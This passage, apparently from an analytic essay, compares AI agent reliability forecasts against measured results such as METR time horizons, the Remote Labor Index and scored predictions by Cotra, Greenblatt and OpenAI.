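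Naam's claim about growth casts more doubt on the forecasts than his ratios do. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Measuring tasks by an insider's time instead of a contractor's would change the level of a horizon but not its growth rate, provided the ratio between the two times stayed the same. The rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates also shows almost no growth between March and October. Forecasts for 99% reliability usually assume that the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace. If only the 50% horizon is growing quickly in real work, the dates in those forecasts are much too early. A few months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't establish whether that is happening, but OpenAI could test it by publishing success rates for tasks under two hours.

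### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on a wider range of work, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do in fields such as video, architecture and 3D modelling. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

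The index compares AI work with a professional's finished work, so it has no human failure rate, and a score of 100% isn't the human standard. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project, evaluators would presumably prefer the original version about half the time, apart from ties. Fable 5.2 may therefore be closer to a typical freelancer than 41.3% suggests, though nobody has tested freelancers this way.

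Degraded-human models can explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, but they may be too flexible for the rise to be strong evidence for them. If all the projects were equally long and the hazard rate were constant, the rise would require a half-life 4.2 times as long, or a doubling about every six months. With METR's logistic curve and its usual slope, it would require a horizon 47 times as long, or a doubling every 2.3 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two, so the rise is consistent with METR's trend, but a much smaller or larger rise would have been consistent with it too.

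The success rate is more informative. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, and Ord's formula gives an agent with a 27-hour half-life a 74% chance of completing a task of that length. Fable 5.2's lower score suggests that horizons measured mainly on software overstate how well agents do in other fields. The comparison is crude because some projects took much longer than the median and the evaluators' standard differs from METR's pass marks.

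The early failures fit the different-failure view well. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often submitted incomplete work, and sometimes corrupt or empty files, which a freelancer who could do the job would rarely send to a client. But the rapid rise counts against the version of that view that treats such failures as a lasting limit on AI. Anyone who held it would have badly underestimated the next year's progress.

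Fable 5.2 still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and the overall score doesn't show whether these are mostly the projects that took freelancers longest. If they are, a degraded-human model would predict the failures well. If they include many short and simple projects, clients would need to check even the easy work.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

The original *AI 2027* scenario's forecast of AI reliability was wrong about both how fast AI would improve and how it would fail. A commenter under tdo's post read the scenario's fastest-growing line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, the best measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so reaching four hours required four doublings. By the end of the year, the best figure was 32 minutes, just over one doubling.

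Over the same period, the best 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. If the 80% horizon had grown equally fast, the forecast would still have been 1.7 doublings too high because it overestimated the pace of progress. The other 1.2 doublings of the shortfall came from misjudging how AI fails, since the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon. Someone who followed only the 50% horizon would have missed this second error. The split is approximate because Claude Opus 4.5's record 50% horizon has a very wide margin of error.

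Forecasts made in 2026 tended to err in the other direction. On 14 January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from the trend since 2019, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised it because growth seemed to have sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. METR, where she now works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

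METR's 27-hour figure from November comes from new, harder tasks, so it supports Cotra's January forecast less than it appears to. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months over the following year and reached 27 hours on the new tasks, they would have started at about 2.7 hours on those tasks. An hour on the new scale therefore seems to correspond to about two hours on the old one, which would put the best models at around 54 hours on the scale Cotra used. By this rough estimate, her January forecast was too low by a factor of about two and her March guess was too high by about the same factor, and each error amounts to only about four months of progress.

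Cotra also made a harder-to-score prediction about how AI fails. She argued that month-long projects usually divide into smaller pieces, so agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. In Ord's model, dividing a task helps only if someone catches and repairs bad pieces before later pieces depend on them. Cotra expects agents to be patient enough to do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams do, but she doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Agents have already completed some huge, precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, so the prediction has some support where the pieces are easy to test.

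Some researchers also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If it explained just over half, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.45 times the historical rate, more than Greenblatt expected.

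This is an error about pace, and it doesn't show that AI fails less often than Greenblatt thought. Researchers can work faster with an unreliable agent if they catch its mistakes easily. The result may also be specific to Anthropic. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work.

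OpenAI's own forecast is harder to score because it didn't include a failure rate. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced that it had succeeded in a September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The curve through OpenAI's October results, extended to a task of three working days, gives an agent about a 17% chance of finishing without help. Human direction would raise that chance, and the researchers' tasks may not all have been well defined, so this estimate doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement. But most employers would expect a human intern to have a higher success rate than 17%. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher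 by March 2028, and whether it meets that goal will again depend on how often the system is allowed to fail.
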